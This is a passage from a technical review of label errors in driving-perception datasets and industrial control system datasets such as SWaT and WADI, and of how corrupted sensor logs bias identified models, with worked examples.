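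The Lyft dataset is closer to commercial practice, since a leading vendor labelled it. Kang and colleagues found so many errors in it that they didn't try to count individual boxes. They did count every missing object in one 15-second scene from an internal dataset, which BigDATAwire's *Stanford Researchers Detail New Method for Error Detection in Perception Data* identifies as the Toyota Research Institute's. Annotators had missed 24 objects entirely. But the scene had already failed an audit, so 24 is probably not typical.

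Their tool, Fixy, finds missing objects in four steps:

1. Run a detector over the scene.
2. Match its boxes to the human labels in each frame, and link boxes that overlap from one frame to the next.
3. Discard every track that contains a human label.
4. Rank the remaining tracks by how plausible their sizes and speeds are, compared with earlier labels.

Fixy ranks a truck-sized object that moves smoothly high and a box that changes size from frame to frame low. It found 18 of the 24 missing objects. On the Lyft data, 69% of its ten top-ranked candidates per scene were real errors, compared with 39% at best for an older method based on hand-written rules. Fixy also found a motorcycle that the internal audit had missed. The motorcycle was close to the recording car, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

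Kang and colleagues searched for gaps within labelled tracks and found only one, which suggests that annotators usually miss an object throughout a scene rather than in scattered frames. However, the search could only find gaps where the detector had produced a box, so it would have missed any object that both the annotator and the detector overlooked.

Penquitt and colleagues first asked crowd workers to mark every person in the KITTI images. Eleven people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. The researchers collected more answers where people disagreed. They calculated the probability that a box contains a pedestrian by multiplying the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "standing or walking". If ten of eleven answer "human" and nine of eleven answer "standing or walking", the probability is 0.74.

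The error rate depends on the cut-off for this probability and on which pedestrians count. The 18% figure uses a cut-off of 0.8, counts only pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, and excludes regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". The 49% figure uses a cut-off of 0.5 and includes everyone, even people whom KITTI's rules told annotators to leave out. The study calls 18% a minimum, but its own figures give 129 errors, or about 13% by the same formula, if only pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall count. Three of its six authors work at Quality Match, a data-quality company, although they have released the new labels for others to check.

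Automatic tools missed many of these errors. In one comparison, the new labels revealed 330 pedestrians whose original labels were missing or badly placed. One detector had proposed boxes for 186 of them and another for 260, so a reviewer who checked only one detector's proposals would have missed 144 with the first or 70 with the second. When eleven people instead answered the single question "Is it a pedestrian?", their answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

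Schubert and colleagues used a different tool, which compares each label with a detector's prediction and ranks the largest mismatches. Among the 200 most suspicious cases in each dataset, they found 96 errors in KITTI and 34 in BDD, another driving dataset. These counts aren't error rates, because the cases weren't a random sample. Most of the KITTI errors were phantoms, often boxes left on vehicles that were no longer visible, and the same mistake sometimes appeared in several consecutive frames.

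### Boxes in the wrong place on moving objects

A lidar typically takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but datasets usually give all the boxes in a scan the same timestamp. If an object is moving, this can misplace its box by the object's speed times the delay, just as a wrong timestamp would. For example, if a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and an annotator fits its box to laser points recorded 30 milliseconds after the official time, the box is 0.9 metres too far forward. The error may not be visible on the screen, because the box can still fit the points perfectly.

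In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ten sequences from each of three datasets. For each moving object, they searched for a smooth path with plausible speed, acceleration and turning. They moved every laser point to where it would have been at the official time and chose the path whose boxes best fitted the moved points. They estimated the error as the difference between the old and new boxes.

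| Dataset | Spread along the direction of travel | Spread sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.36 m | 0.55 m |
| MAN TruckScenes | 2.54 m | 1.19 m |
| The team's own data | 2.17 m | 0.69 m |

The table gives the spread as three standard deviations, so a typical error is much smaller than the figures shown. The largest errors were about 2.5 metres. Errors grew with the object's speed but not its distance. Boxes in Argoverse 2 tended to be too far forward and those in the other two datasets too far back, as expected from the timing of their scans.

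These figures come from a small sample, and the Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest objects. The errors are relative to boxes that the team calculated, not independently measured positions. The corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of the moved points than the originals, but this is weak evidence because the method chose boxes partly for containing those points. The pattern in speed and direction is more convincing.

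The team also tested how much such errors could affect a benchmark. They treated the original Argoverse 2 validation labels as correct and added random errors of the size they had measured. Average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both false detections and missed objects, fell from 30.5 to 26.0 for an existing detector, VoxelNeXt. VoxelNeXt had beaten an earlier detector by only 2.3 points, so label errors could decide which of two detectors appears better. The team did not retrain a detector, so the test doesn't show how much worse one becomes when it is trained on misplaced boxes.

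### Why more data removes some errors and not others

Training pushes a detector's score for a region towards the fraction of similar regions that are labelled. If annotators miss a fraction q of pedestrians with a certain appearance, a detector that recognises such pedestrians perfectly will learn to give them a score of about 1 − q.

Suppose 90% of pedestrians in a dataset are near and 10% are distant. In both rows below, annotators miss 7.8% of all pedestrians.

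| Missing labels | Near pedestrians missed | Distant pedestrians missed | Learned score, near | Learned score, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mostly distant | 2% | 60% | 0.98 | 0.40 |

If the software accepts detections with a score above 0.5, labels missing at random have little effect. They lower every score slightly, and a larger dataset evens out chance differences between kinds of pedestrian. But if most of the missing labels belong to distant pedestrians, the software rejects detections of those pedestrians, even at the same overall error rate. More data labelled in the same way doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimated score of 0.40 for distant pedestrians more precise.

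Similarly, averaging over many boxes reduces independent position errors but not a shared timing error. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 45 centimetres, their average over 10,000 boxes is typically within half a centimetre of zero. If every box on a car moving at 20 metres per second is 30 milliseconds ahead of the car's true position, the average stays 60 centimetres too far forward however many boxes there are.

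Averaging also depends on the number of separate mistakes. If an annotator overlooks a cyclist who is visible for five seconds at ten frames a second, the dataset lacks 50 boxes because of one mistake. Kang and colleagues found that annotators tend to miss whole objects, which suggests that the number of objects matters more here than the number of frames.

Some evidence suggests that real omissions are systematic. Of the 683 pedestrians missing from the KITTI labels under the broadest count, 526 were less than 40 pixels tall. KITTI's rules don't require labels for the shortest pedestrians, but 297 of the 526 were tall enough to require one unless they stood in a "don't care" region. Small pedestrians may also be more numerous, so these counts don't show that the labels omit them at a higher rate.

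### What bad labels do to a detector

Schubert and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by altering 20% of the training labels in two datasets. They deleted a quarter of the affected labels, gave a quarter the wrong class, shifted a quarter and copied the rest into other images as labels for objects that weren't there. On BDD, the average precision of one detector fell from 52.1 to 50.3 and that of a larger one from 56.8 to 52.9. Both detectors tolerated a large share of random errors fairly well, but the test provides little evidence about errors concentrated on one kind of object.

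Chan and colleagues measured the effect of real errors by training detectors on three sets of labels for KITTI MoSeg: the original labels, the originals with phantoms and duplicates removed, and new labels for every vehicle a human annotator could identify. The new training set had 40% more boxes than the original. The table gives average precision for two of the detectors, each tested on both the original and the new labels.

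| Training labels | Faster R-CNN, original test labels | Faster R-CNN, new test labels | DETR, original test labels | DETR, new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2 | 80.9 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| Phantoms removed | 80.6 | 79.6 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| New | 78.0 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 75.5 |

Training on the new labels raised the two detectors' scores on the new test labels by 4.4 and 10.9 points. Removing phantoms alone did not raise either score. Adding missing vehicles may therefore have mattered more, although the new labels also changed the size of many boxes.

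Training Faster R-CNN on the new labels seemed to make it worse when it was tested on the original labels, the opposite of the result on the new test labels. The detector may have found real vehicles that had no label in the original test set, which counted as false detections. A team with only the original test labels might have concluded that the relabelling was a waste of money.

The study reports one score for each combination, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Part of the improvement may also come from training and testing on labels drawn in the same style. A third detector, YOLOv5, also seemed to improve, but three of its four scores for the original labels are identical to those for another set of labels, which looks like a copying error.

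### From a missing pedestrian to late braking

Training usually treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background. A common training loss for a background region is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the detector gives to an object being there. The loss is 3.0 if the detector correctly gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.95, but only 0.05 if it gives a probability of 0.05. Training therefore lowers the probability the detector gives to that pedestrian and to others who look similar. A "don't care" region prevents this if the training software leaves it out of the loss, but someone has to mark it first.

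Audits have measured the missing labels, and Chan and colleagues' results show that better vehicle labels can improve a detector. The claim that missing labels for small pedestrians make a detector miss small pedestrians is an inference from how training works. The effect on braking is a further inference, which simple arithmetic can illustrate.

In images from a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 25 pixels tall at 48 metres and 40 pixels tall at 30 metres. A car that travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 43 metres to stop. It stops in time if its detector recognises the pedestrian at 48 metres. But if the detector has learned to ignore anyone less than 40 pixels tall, the car starts braking 18 metres later and reaches the pedestrian at almost 13 metres per second.

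Chan and colleagues suggest that distant vehicles are not an immediate safety concern, which is reasonable in slow traffic. At 10 metres per second, the same car needs only 13 metres to stop. Radar or lidar may also detect a person the camera model misses. The harm from the missing labels therefore depends on the car's speed and its other sensors.

### From a misplaced box to a wrong gap

Suppose a detector learns to place its boxes as the annotators did, and the labels were fitted to laser points captured δ seconds after the official time. If the software has already corrected for the recording car's own motion, then for a car ahead travelling in the same direction at speed v,

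estimated gap = true gap + vδ.

The error depends on the other car's speed over the ground, not on its speed relative to the recording car. With v = 30 metres per second and δ = 0.03 seconds, the gap looks 0.9 metres longer than it is. A cruise control set to keep a 45-metre gap would settle at a true gap of 44.1 metres. If the points were captured before the official time, δ is negative and the controlled car follows slightly farther back than intended. For an oncoming car the effect reverses, so a box that lags behind the car makes it look farther away.

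A steady error in position does little harm to an estimate of speed, because it cancels when software subtracts one position from the next. The trouble starts when δ changes between frames, for example because an annotator fits one box to points from one lidar and the next box to points from another. The speed calculated from the two boxes is then wrong by

v(δ₂ − δ₁)/Δt,

where Δt is the time between frames. If δ goes from 0 to −0.035 seconds in frames 0.1 seconds apart, a car at a steady 30 metres per second appears to slow to 19.5. Tracking software would smooth out much of this. But a model that learns from the labelled tracks to predict other drivers' behaviour could receive examples of hard braking that never happened.

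Justo Miro and colleagues measured the misplaced labels, within the limits of their method. They think detectors trained on these labels are likely to perform worse on the road, but leave the retraining needed to test this for future work. The errors in gap and speed given here were calculated on the assumption that a detector reproduces the offset in its training labels. It might reproduce only part of the offset, because the offset depends on each object's speed, which the detector has to infer from the scan.

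Label errors can also affect a driving policy directly. Some policies learn from a list of labelled objects and the human driver's actions. If the driver braked for a pedestrian whom the annotators missed, the data correctly record the braking but omit the pedestrian. A policy trained to imitate the driver can then only associate the braking with something else in the scene, such as a parked van or a junction.

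## Event labels in industrial data

Labels in industrial data usually mark stretches of time, such as "normal until 14:10, under attack until 14:20". They are harder to check than a box around a cyclist in an image, because a plant's log often doesn't show when a fault began. The times may come from alarm logs, operators' notes, work orders or, if researchers staged the events, the experiment's timetable. The typical errors are therefore wrong start or end times and missing events.

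Most labelled attacks come from test plants. Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021), in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*, explain that staging attacks in a working plant could damage its equipment or disrupt its process.

### SWaT, WADI and HAI

SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It filters 5 gallons of water a minute in six stages. Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran it around the clock for 11 days from 22 December 2015 and logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second. Their paper, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017), describes seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks, which they launched by altering messages on the plant's network. In one attack, they tried to overflow a tank by shutting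 off a pump and making a level sensor report 700 millimetres for 12 minutes.

Many researchers rely on SWaT. Lin, Verwer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education*, report that 412 of the 450 download requests the laboratory had handled by the end of August 2019 included SWaT. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and found that researchers tested their methods on an average of only 1.3 datasets per paper. An oddity in the labels of one popular dataset can therefore affect many published results.

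WADI is a water distribution plant at the same university and can take its water from SWaT. HAI combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. The table shows the versions used in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 51 | 123 | 86 |
| Rows of normal data for training | 495,000 | 784,542 | 896,400 |
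| Rows of test data | 449,920 | 172,800 | 284,400 |
| Test rows labelled as attack | 12.1% | 5.8% | 4.0% |

Other releases differ. The version of HAI in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), for example, has 59 variables.

The row counts for SWaT don't match the usual description of seven normal days and four attack days. At one row a second, the normal file covers 5.7 days and the attack file 5.2. Anyone who joined the two files and labeled the first seven days as normal would give that label to more than a day of the attack file, including any attacks in that time.

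### Problems with the published labels

Goh and colleagues logged the start and end of every attack in SWaT and later used those times to label the rows by hand. Each attack label therefore begins at launch, although they note that some attacks do not take effect immediately. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the delay is sometimes several minutes. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 18 attacks with no observable influence on the process.

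The attack label ends when the attack does, but the plant may take much longer to recover. After the 12-minute attack on the tank, the water level took nearly two hours to settle. Unless another attack started in the meantime, the dataset labels all of that recovery as normal. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) shows a similarly slow recovery after an attack meant to empty the first tank. Goh and colleagues also launched a few ten-minute attacks with only ten minutes between them, so the plant may still have been recovering from one when the next began.

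The normal data are also flawed, because they include the plant's start-up. Goh and colleagues started with empty tanks, and the plant took five to six hours to fill them and reach its usual operating state. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) removes the first six hours before training. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* removes only the first 2%, which is less than three hours if the file has 495,000 rows, so part of the start-up remains.

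Sources disagree even on the number of attacks in the SWaT dataset. Goh and colleagues give 36, while the dataset's web page, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives 41. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* counts 35 events because two attacks ran back to back. It also reports that the times of one attack match nothing in the published list, and that the listed cause of another matches none of the recorded channels.

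Goh and colleagues write that the attacks lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* finds one labelled stretch of about ten hours, and *DAICS* (2020) gives nine hours as the maximum. Alikhani (2026), in *DKD-KAN*, counts 54,621 attack rows in total, or about 15 hours, so the longest event accounts for roughly two thirds of them. If researchers compute recall row by row, a detector that detects only this event would score about 65%, and one that detects every attack except this one would score about 35%.

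WADI's original release had no label column. Researchers had to copy the attack times from a timetable in a separate PDF, which Alikhani says contains errors. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the university published a label file and corrected the dates in December 2019. It also removed readings taken while the plant was unstable, all of which the first release had presented as normal operation. Woo and colleagues' training file covers 9.1 days instead of the original 14. If they used the corrected version without other cuts, the unstable periods made up about a third of the data first presented as normal.

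Data recorded without attacks can still come from a faulty plant. In December 2023, SUTD recorded both plants for more than 100 hours without attacks and called the result a clean dataset. During the run, the operators kept the flow to one WADI tank at zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor.

Network traffic datasets have similar problems. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) explains that researchers usually label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim, a method prone to error. It also identifies datasets whose timestamps contradict their documentation.

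### A ten-minute attack, second by second

Suppose a plant logs one sample a second. An attack lasts 10 minutes, but the readings don't change for the first two. After the attack ends, the plant needs another 15 minutes to recover.

| Time since launch | Readings | Label | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 minutes | Look normal | Attack | 120 |
| 2–10 minutes | Disturbed | Attack | 480 |
| 10–25 minutes | Disturbed | Normal | 900 |

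The first 120 labels are correct for a detector that reads network messages, but for one that receives only process readings, they label normal behaviour as an attack.

The recovery period may do the most harm to a supervised classifier, which learns from examples of both classes. Only 480 of the 1,380 disturbed samples, or 35%, have the attack label. If the classifier cannot tell the disturbed samples apart, it will learn this share as their attack probability, as with the missing pedestrian labels, and with a threshold of 0.5 it will call them all normal. In practice, recovery may look different from an attack, which would reduce the harm. Giving attack samples more weight in training would also raise the probability but cause more alarms during recovery.

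A normal-only detector is affected if its training data come from the same log. Suppose an engineer takes one day of data, deletes the 600 samples labelled as attack and trains on the remaining 85,800, about 1% of which are from the recovery. The engineer then sets the alarm threshold so that 0.1% of the training samples (about 86) exceed it. If the recovery samples have the highest anomaly scores, an attack must score higher than about 90% of the recovery samples to raise an alarm. SWaT's separate normal file avoids this problem, but not the start-up problem.

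Wrong boundaries also distort test scores, even for a perfect detector. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of attack samples caught, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The last column uses point adjustment, a common scoring rule that counts a whole labelled event as caught if the detector raises an alarm at any moment during it.

| When the detector raises an alarm | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
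|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the readings are disturbed | 35% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| From minute 2 until the attack ends | 100% | 80% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| For one second during the attack | 100% | 0.2% | 0.003 | 1.00 |

The detector that follows the state of the plant exactly has a precision of 35%, because its alarms during the recovery count as false alarms under the labels. Point adjustment corrects for the late start but not for the recovery, and it gives a perfect score to a detector that raised an alarm for a single second. For SWaT's 12-minute attack with almost two hours of recovery, a detector that followed the plant's state exactly would have a precision of about 10%.

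Some scores measure speed instead. Lin and colleagues describe a competition based on a simulated water network, called BATADAL, in which half of the score depended on how quickly a detector raised an alarm. The rule for each attack was

speed score = 1 − (time from launch to alarm)/(length of attack).

In the example, a detector that responds to the first disturbed sample scores 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. A detector that uses only the process readings could score higher only by luck.

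Another approach is to count alarms as correct if they come shortly before or after a labelled event. A tolerance of 15 minutes on each side would cover the whole recovery, but it would widen a ten-minute event to a 40-minute window in which random alarms also count as correct. *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences* (2020) found in simulations that even moderate tolerances can make a detector look better than it is. It recommends shuffling the labels at random and checking how often the detector would score as well by chance.

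*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* avoids the recovery periods in SWaT by taking the normal samples in its test set from the end of the normal file. This may make the test too easy in a different way. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports that the baselines of SWaT's chemical sensors shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings, and leaves these sensors out of training. A detector that uses them could tell many attack samples from normal ones just by recognising which recording they came from.

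### Maintenance records as fault labels

Plants rarely damage equipment on purpose to collect data, so labels for ordinary faults often have to come from maintenance records. A work order usually gives the date of the repair, but the fault may have begun weeks earlier. One approach is to label a fixed period before each repair as faulty.

Suppose a pump bearing starts to wear 30 days before a technician replaces it, and an analyst labels the last seven days as faulty. The other 23 days count as normal, although they show the early wear that a maintenance model should recognise. If the pump also stood idle for the last three days while the plant waited for a part, nearly half of the "faulty" data show a stopped pump. A classifier could score well by detecting that the pump is off, which the operators already know.

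A longer period doesn't necessarily help. Labelling the last 60 days as faulty would include all of the wear, but also 30 days when the bearing was healthy. Technicians also replace some parts on a schedule, and unless the work order records this, the analyst will label a healthy machine as faulty.

Faults that nobody reports are labelled as normal operation. If a plant has ten similar blockages and operators clear four of them without filing a work order, a detector that finds all ten appears to have four false alarms and a precision of 60%. If operators left six unreported, a classifier trained on these labels would classify such blockages as normal at a threshold of 0.5. Small faults that an operator can fix in a minute are probably the most likely to go unreported, so more data won't average out this error.

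These numbers are only illustrative. Measuring the real error would require independent evidence of when each fault began, such as continuous vibration readings or regular inspections. Maintenance labels are still worth collecting, even for attack detectors. Tantawy recommends that security datasets include the most probable equipment failures with their own labels, because a detector trained without examples of a failure may classify it as an attack.

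### The dispute over anomaly benchmarks

The sharpest criticism of event labels concerns other datasets, from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and a research laboratory, which many papers use to compare detectors. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) argues that most of the series in these datasets have at least one of four flaws: the anomalies are too easy to find, there are too many of them, they cluster near the end of the series, or the labels are wrong.

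The evidence that some labels are wrong is a set of examples. One Yahoo series has a single flat stretch that is only partly labelled as an anomaly. Another has two almost identical dropouts, but only one is labelled. In a NASA recording from the Mars Science Laboratory, the signal freezes three times, but only one freeze is labelled.

Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that they think deserve a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and a large protest. They also attribute the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero.

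Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the datasets' creators may have had information that isn't in the data. They don't estimate what share of the labels is wrong. Their examples are strong evidence that these benchmarks contain labelling errors, but don't show how common the errors are.

Wu and Keogh separated the anomalies from the rest of the data with a single line of code in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%), for example by flagging any jump above a certain size. But they searched for settings that worked for each series separately. The result shows that the anomalies are easy to separate once someone knows where they are, and is weaker evidence that a simple rule would find them in new data. Wu and Keogh reply that complex detectors often have ten or more adjustable settings themselves.

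They recommended abandoning all four collections and released a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, with one anomaly in each test series. To make sure the labels were correct, they often confirmed anomalies with evidence from outside the series, such as an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time as a patient's pulse signal. In other series they inserted the anomaly themselves, for example by replacing one right-foot step in a walking record with a step of the same person's weak left foot.

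SWaT, WADI and HAI were not among the datasets they criticised. SWaT's attack log is also outside evidence, because the experimenters knew when they launched each attack. But the log can't establish when the plant was disturbed, which is where most of the boundary errors arise.

Later work has largely accepted the criticism. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) agrees that most popular datasets are unsuitable. In TEP, a dataset from a simulated chemical plant, it found single time steps labelled normal between anomalous ones, and it suggests that these may be mislabelled. But it partly defends datasets whose anomalies come late in a series, since machines usually work normally before they fail. *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) adds that several scores designed for prolonged events are easy to game, so correcting the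 labels alone would not make comparisons reliable.

*PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and uses a newer benchmark, TSB-AD, in which Liu and Paparrizos (2024) corrected inconsistent labels. The paper lists the restriction to one anomaly per series among the flaws of earlier benchmarks, whereas Wu and Keogh consider one the ideal number. With exactly one anomaly, a detector only has to pick the most likely location, which simplifies scoring and avoids arguments about thresholds. Wu and Keogh accept that false alarms then need a separate test. A series with one anomaly also can't test how a detector performs when a second attack begins before the plant has recovered from the first, as may have happened in SWaT.

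## How the pattern of corruption changes an identified model

Two logs with the same share of false readings can produce very different models. For example, a loose wire causes a brief error every few minutes in one log, while in the other a sensor sticks for a week and otherwise works perfectly. The difference appears even in a system identification problem where the learner has to find only one number.

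### A plant with one unknown number

Suppose a plant's deviation from its normal level shrinks by a tenth at every step, while random disturbances keep pushing it away again:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + wₜ

The disturbance w has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nobody controls the plant from this sensor, so a false reading doesn't change how the plant moves. The log contains 10,000 readings yₜ. The learner knows the form of the equation but not the 0.9, and looks for the number a that makes the sum of (yₜ₊₁ − a yₜ)² as small as possible. The solution is

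a = Σ yₜyₜ₊₁ / Σ yₜ².

In a long healthy log, xₜ² averages 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.26, and the product xₜxₜ₊₁ averages 0.9 × 5.26, or 4.74. Dividing the second average by the first gives 0.9, so least squares recovers the correct coefficient.

Now suppose 5% of the readings are wrong. Each false reading is yₜ = xₜ + θₜ, where θₜ is 10 or −10, and θₜ is zero everywhere else. If the errors have nothing to do with the state of the plant, the estimate becomes

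a = (4.74 + average of θₜθₜ₊₁) / (5.26 + average of θₜ²).

The average of θₜ² is 5% of 100, or 5, for every pattern, but the average of θₜθₜ₊₁ varies. It is zero if the errors are scattered and have random signs, because most false readings have correct neighbours and the products from the few adjacent false pairs cancel. It is almost 5 if all the errors are +10 and form one block.

A stuck sensor replaces the true value instead of adding to it, so the calculation changes slightly. For a sensor stuck at 10, the estimate is (0.95 × 4.74 + 5)/(0.95 × 5.26 + 5), or about 0.95.

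The table shows the results for a long log. The third column gives the number of steps a disturbance takes to halve in the fitted model, and the last column gives the average squared residual, which the learner would take to be the variance of w.

| The false 5% | Estimate of 0.9 | Steps to halve | Average squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all readings healthy | 0.90 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Offsets of ±10, random sign, scattered | 0.46 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
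| Offset of +10, one block | 0.95 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| Stuck at +10, one block | 0.95 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| Stuck at the mean, one block | 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.95 |

In a log of 10,000 readings, chance would change these estimates by about 0.01. Adding a constant term to the model changes them even less.

The scattered errors distort the model when a false reading is the starting value of a step, because the data then show the plant about 10 away from normal and fully recovered one step later. Least squares weights each pair of readings by the square of its starting value, so the false 5% of starting values supply slightly more than half of the total weight. The resulting model predicts that disturbances vanish almost at once. When a false reading is instead the outcome of a step, it misses the prediction by 10 in one direction or the other, and these misses cancel.

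An offset of +10 in one block of 500 steps makes the plant appear to stay near 10 without returning to normal, so the identified model underestimates how quickly disturbances fade. Within the block, the readings still follow the plant's true dynamics around a shifted level, so a learner that fitted a separate mean to the block would recover the true value of 0.9.

A sensor stuck at 10 has a similar effect because every pair in the block goes from 10 to 10, which fits a coefficient of exactly 1. If the sensor sticks at the mean instead, each pair goes from 0 to 0, which fits any coefficient, so the healthy readings alone determine the estimate. The learner loses 5% of its data and slightly underestimates the noise, but its model of the plant is correct.

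The size of the errors matters as much as their number, because an error's weight grows with its square. Scattered offsets of ±30 in 1% of readings give an estimate of 0.33, which is worse than offsets of ±10 in 5%. A single missing-value code of −999 left in the log lowers the estimate from all 10,000 readings to about 0.05.

### The persistence of the error

The formula is also a weighted average. If ρ is the average of θₜθₜ₊₁ divided by the average of θₜ², then

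a = (5.26 × 0.9 + 5 × ρ) / (5.26 + 5).

The identified model's persistence is a mix of the plant's persistence, 0.9, and the error's persistence, ρ. When false readings come in separate runs of length L, and each run has a single random sign, ρ is 1 − 1/L. In the next table, 5% of readings are false and the offset is 10 throughout.

| Length of each run | Persistence of the error, ρ | Estimate of 0.9 |
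|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 0 | 0.46 |
| 2 readings | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 readings | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 10 readings | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 100 readings | 0.99 | 0.94 |

When the errors come in runs of ten, the estimated coefficient is still correct, but only because these errors happen to persist as long as the plant's own disturbances. The average squared residual is then 1.95, so the model's noise estimate is still too high. For a plant with a different coefficient, a different run length would leave the coefficient estimate correct.

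A block of errors can also lower the estimate. If a faulty converter alternates between errors of +10 and −10 for 500 steps, ρ is close to −1 and the estimate falls to about −0.03. An analyst who knows only that 5% of the readings are wrong therefore can't tell whether the model is too fast, too slow or about right.

The residuals in the first table are also an unreliable sign of how accurate the model is. Scattered offsets raise the average squared residual to eight times its normal value, which should make an engineer suspicious. The block of +10 offsets leaves it at 1.0, although the model takes twice as long as the plant to recover from a disturbance.

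### Counting the windows that contain a false reading

Many models use more than the latest reading. A model that predicts the next value from the last ten trains on windows of 11 readings. If 5% of readings are wrong independently of each other, the earlier formula gives the share of windows with at least one false reading:

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%.

If the same 500 false readings form one block, only 510 of the 9,990 windows, or 5.1%, contain any of them. In general, a run of L false readings affects L + m − 1 windows of length m, so a single false reading affects m windows. The table assumes a log of 10,000 readings, and its third column assumes evenly spaced runs.

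| Readings per window | Scattered singly | Runs of 10 | One run of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 11 | 43% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 31 | 80% | 20% | 5.3% |

Deleting corrupted windows therefore removes more training data when faults are scattered than when they occur in one block. If someone could identify every false reading and delete every window that contains one, the model with 11-reading windows would keep 57% of its training data after scattered faults and 95% after one block. The model with 31-reading windows would keep only 20% after scattered faults.

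But the damage also depends on how the 500 false readings are distributed among the affected windows. With scattered faults, an affected window has 1.3 false readings on average, so a model can learn to rely on the nine or ten healthy ones. In the block, an affected window has 10.8 false readings on average, and 490 windows have no healthy readings. If the sensor is stuck at 10, all 490 train the model to predict another 10 after ten readings of 10.

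A linear model has to fit a faulty stretch of training data and the healthy data with the same coefficients. A flexible model, such as a neural network, may learn the false behaviour as a separate rule and still predict well elsewhere. This could make the false behaviour harder to notice, because it would appear only when a new record resembled the faulty stretch.

### Corruption that depends on the state of the plant

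Unlike the errors described so far, saturation depends on what the plant is doing, because a sensor saturates only when the true value is beyond its range.

In the one-number plant, a sensor that can't read above 3.8 has little effect on the estimate, which is still about 0.90 even though the true value exceeds the limit 5% of the time. The readings below the limit determine the line well, and the same line applies above the limit because the plant is linear everywhere.

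Many plants are nonlinear. Take a heated tank in which each percent of heater power adds 1 °C to a base of 20 °C. Suppose that above 100 °C a reaction in the liquid also gives off heat, so that each further percent adds 3 °C. The thermometer can't read above 100 °C, so its data don't show the steeper rise.

| Heater power | True temperature | Logged temperature | Line fitted below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
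| 70% | 90 °C | 90 °C | 90 °C |
| 80% | 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |
| 85% | 115 °C | 100 °C | 105 °C |
| 90% | 130 °C | 100 °C | 110 °C |

If the tank spends 5% of its time above 80% power, the contamination fraction is 5% for the whole log but 100% for temperatures above the sensor's limit. A flexible model fitted to every row will predict that raising the power from 80% to 90% has no effect on the temperature. Its prediction at 90% power is 30 °C too low, and removing the saturated rows only reduces the error to 20 °C. A longer log or a better learning method cannot recover the reaction's effect on the temperature, because no row records it. The controller needs the model to be most accurate in this range, because a small change in power has the largest effect there.

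By comparison, a sensor that lost 5% of its readings at random would leave about 95% of the rows above 100 °C intact. Other faults, such as timestamp errors, can also depend on the state of the plant. A machine may vibrate enough to shake a connector loose only at full speed.

Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, simulated another kind of state-dependent error by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 8 at the time steps when the plant was farthest from its resting state. Ordinary least squares improved only slowly as the log grew to 800 steps. Methods that try to find and leave out the corrupted time steps did much better, and one was nearly as accurate as a fit to clean data.

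This result is encouraging for sensors that become noisy at high load, but it doesn't apply to sensors that saturate. If a tank is at 130 °C, a noisy sensor might read 122 or 138, which still shows that the tank is very hot, but a sensor that saturates at 100 °C would read 100.

### Where the error enters

Robust estimators are methods designed to find the right model despite some bad data. The strongest guarantees for them concern attacks that push the plant, which is a different problem from false readings. Written together, the two are

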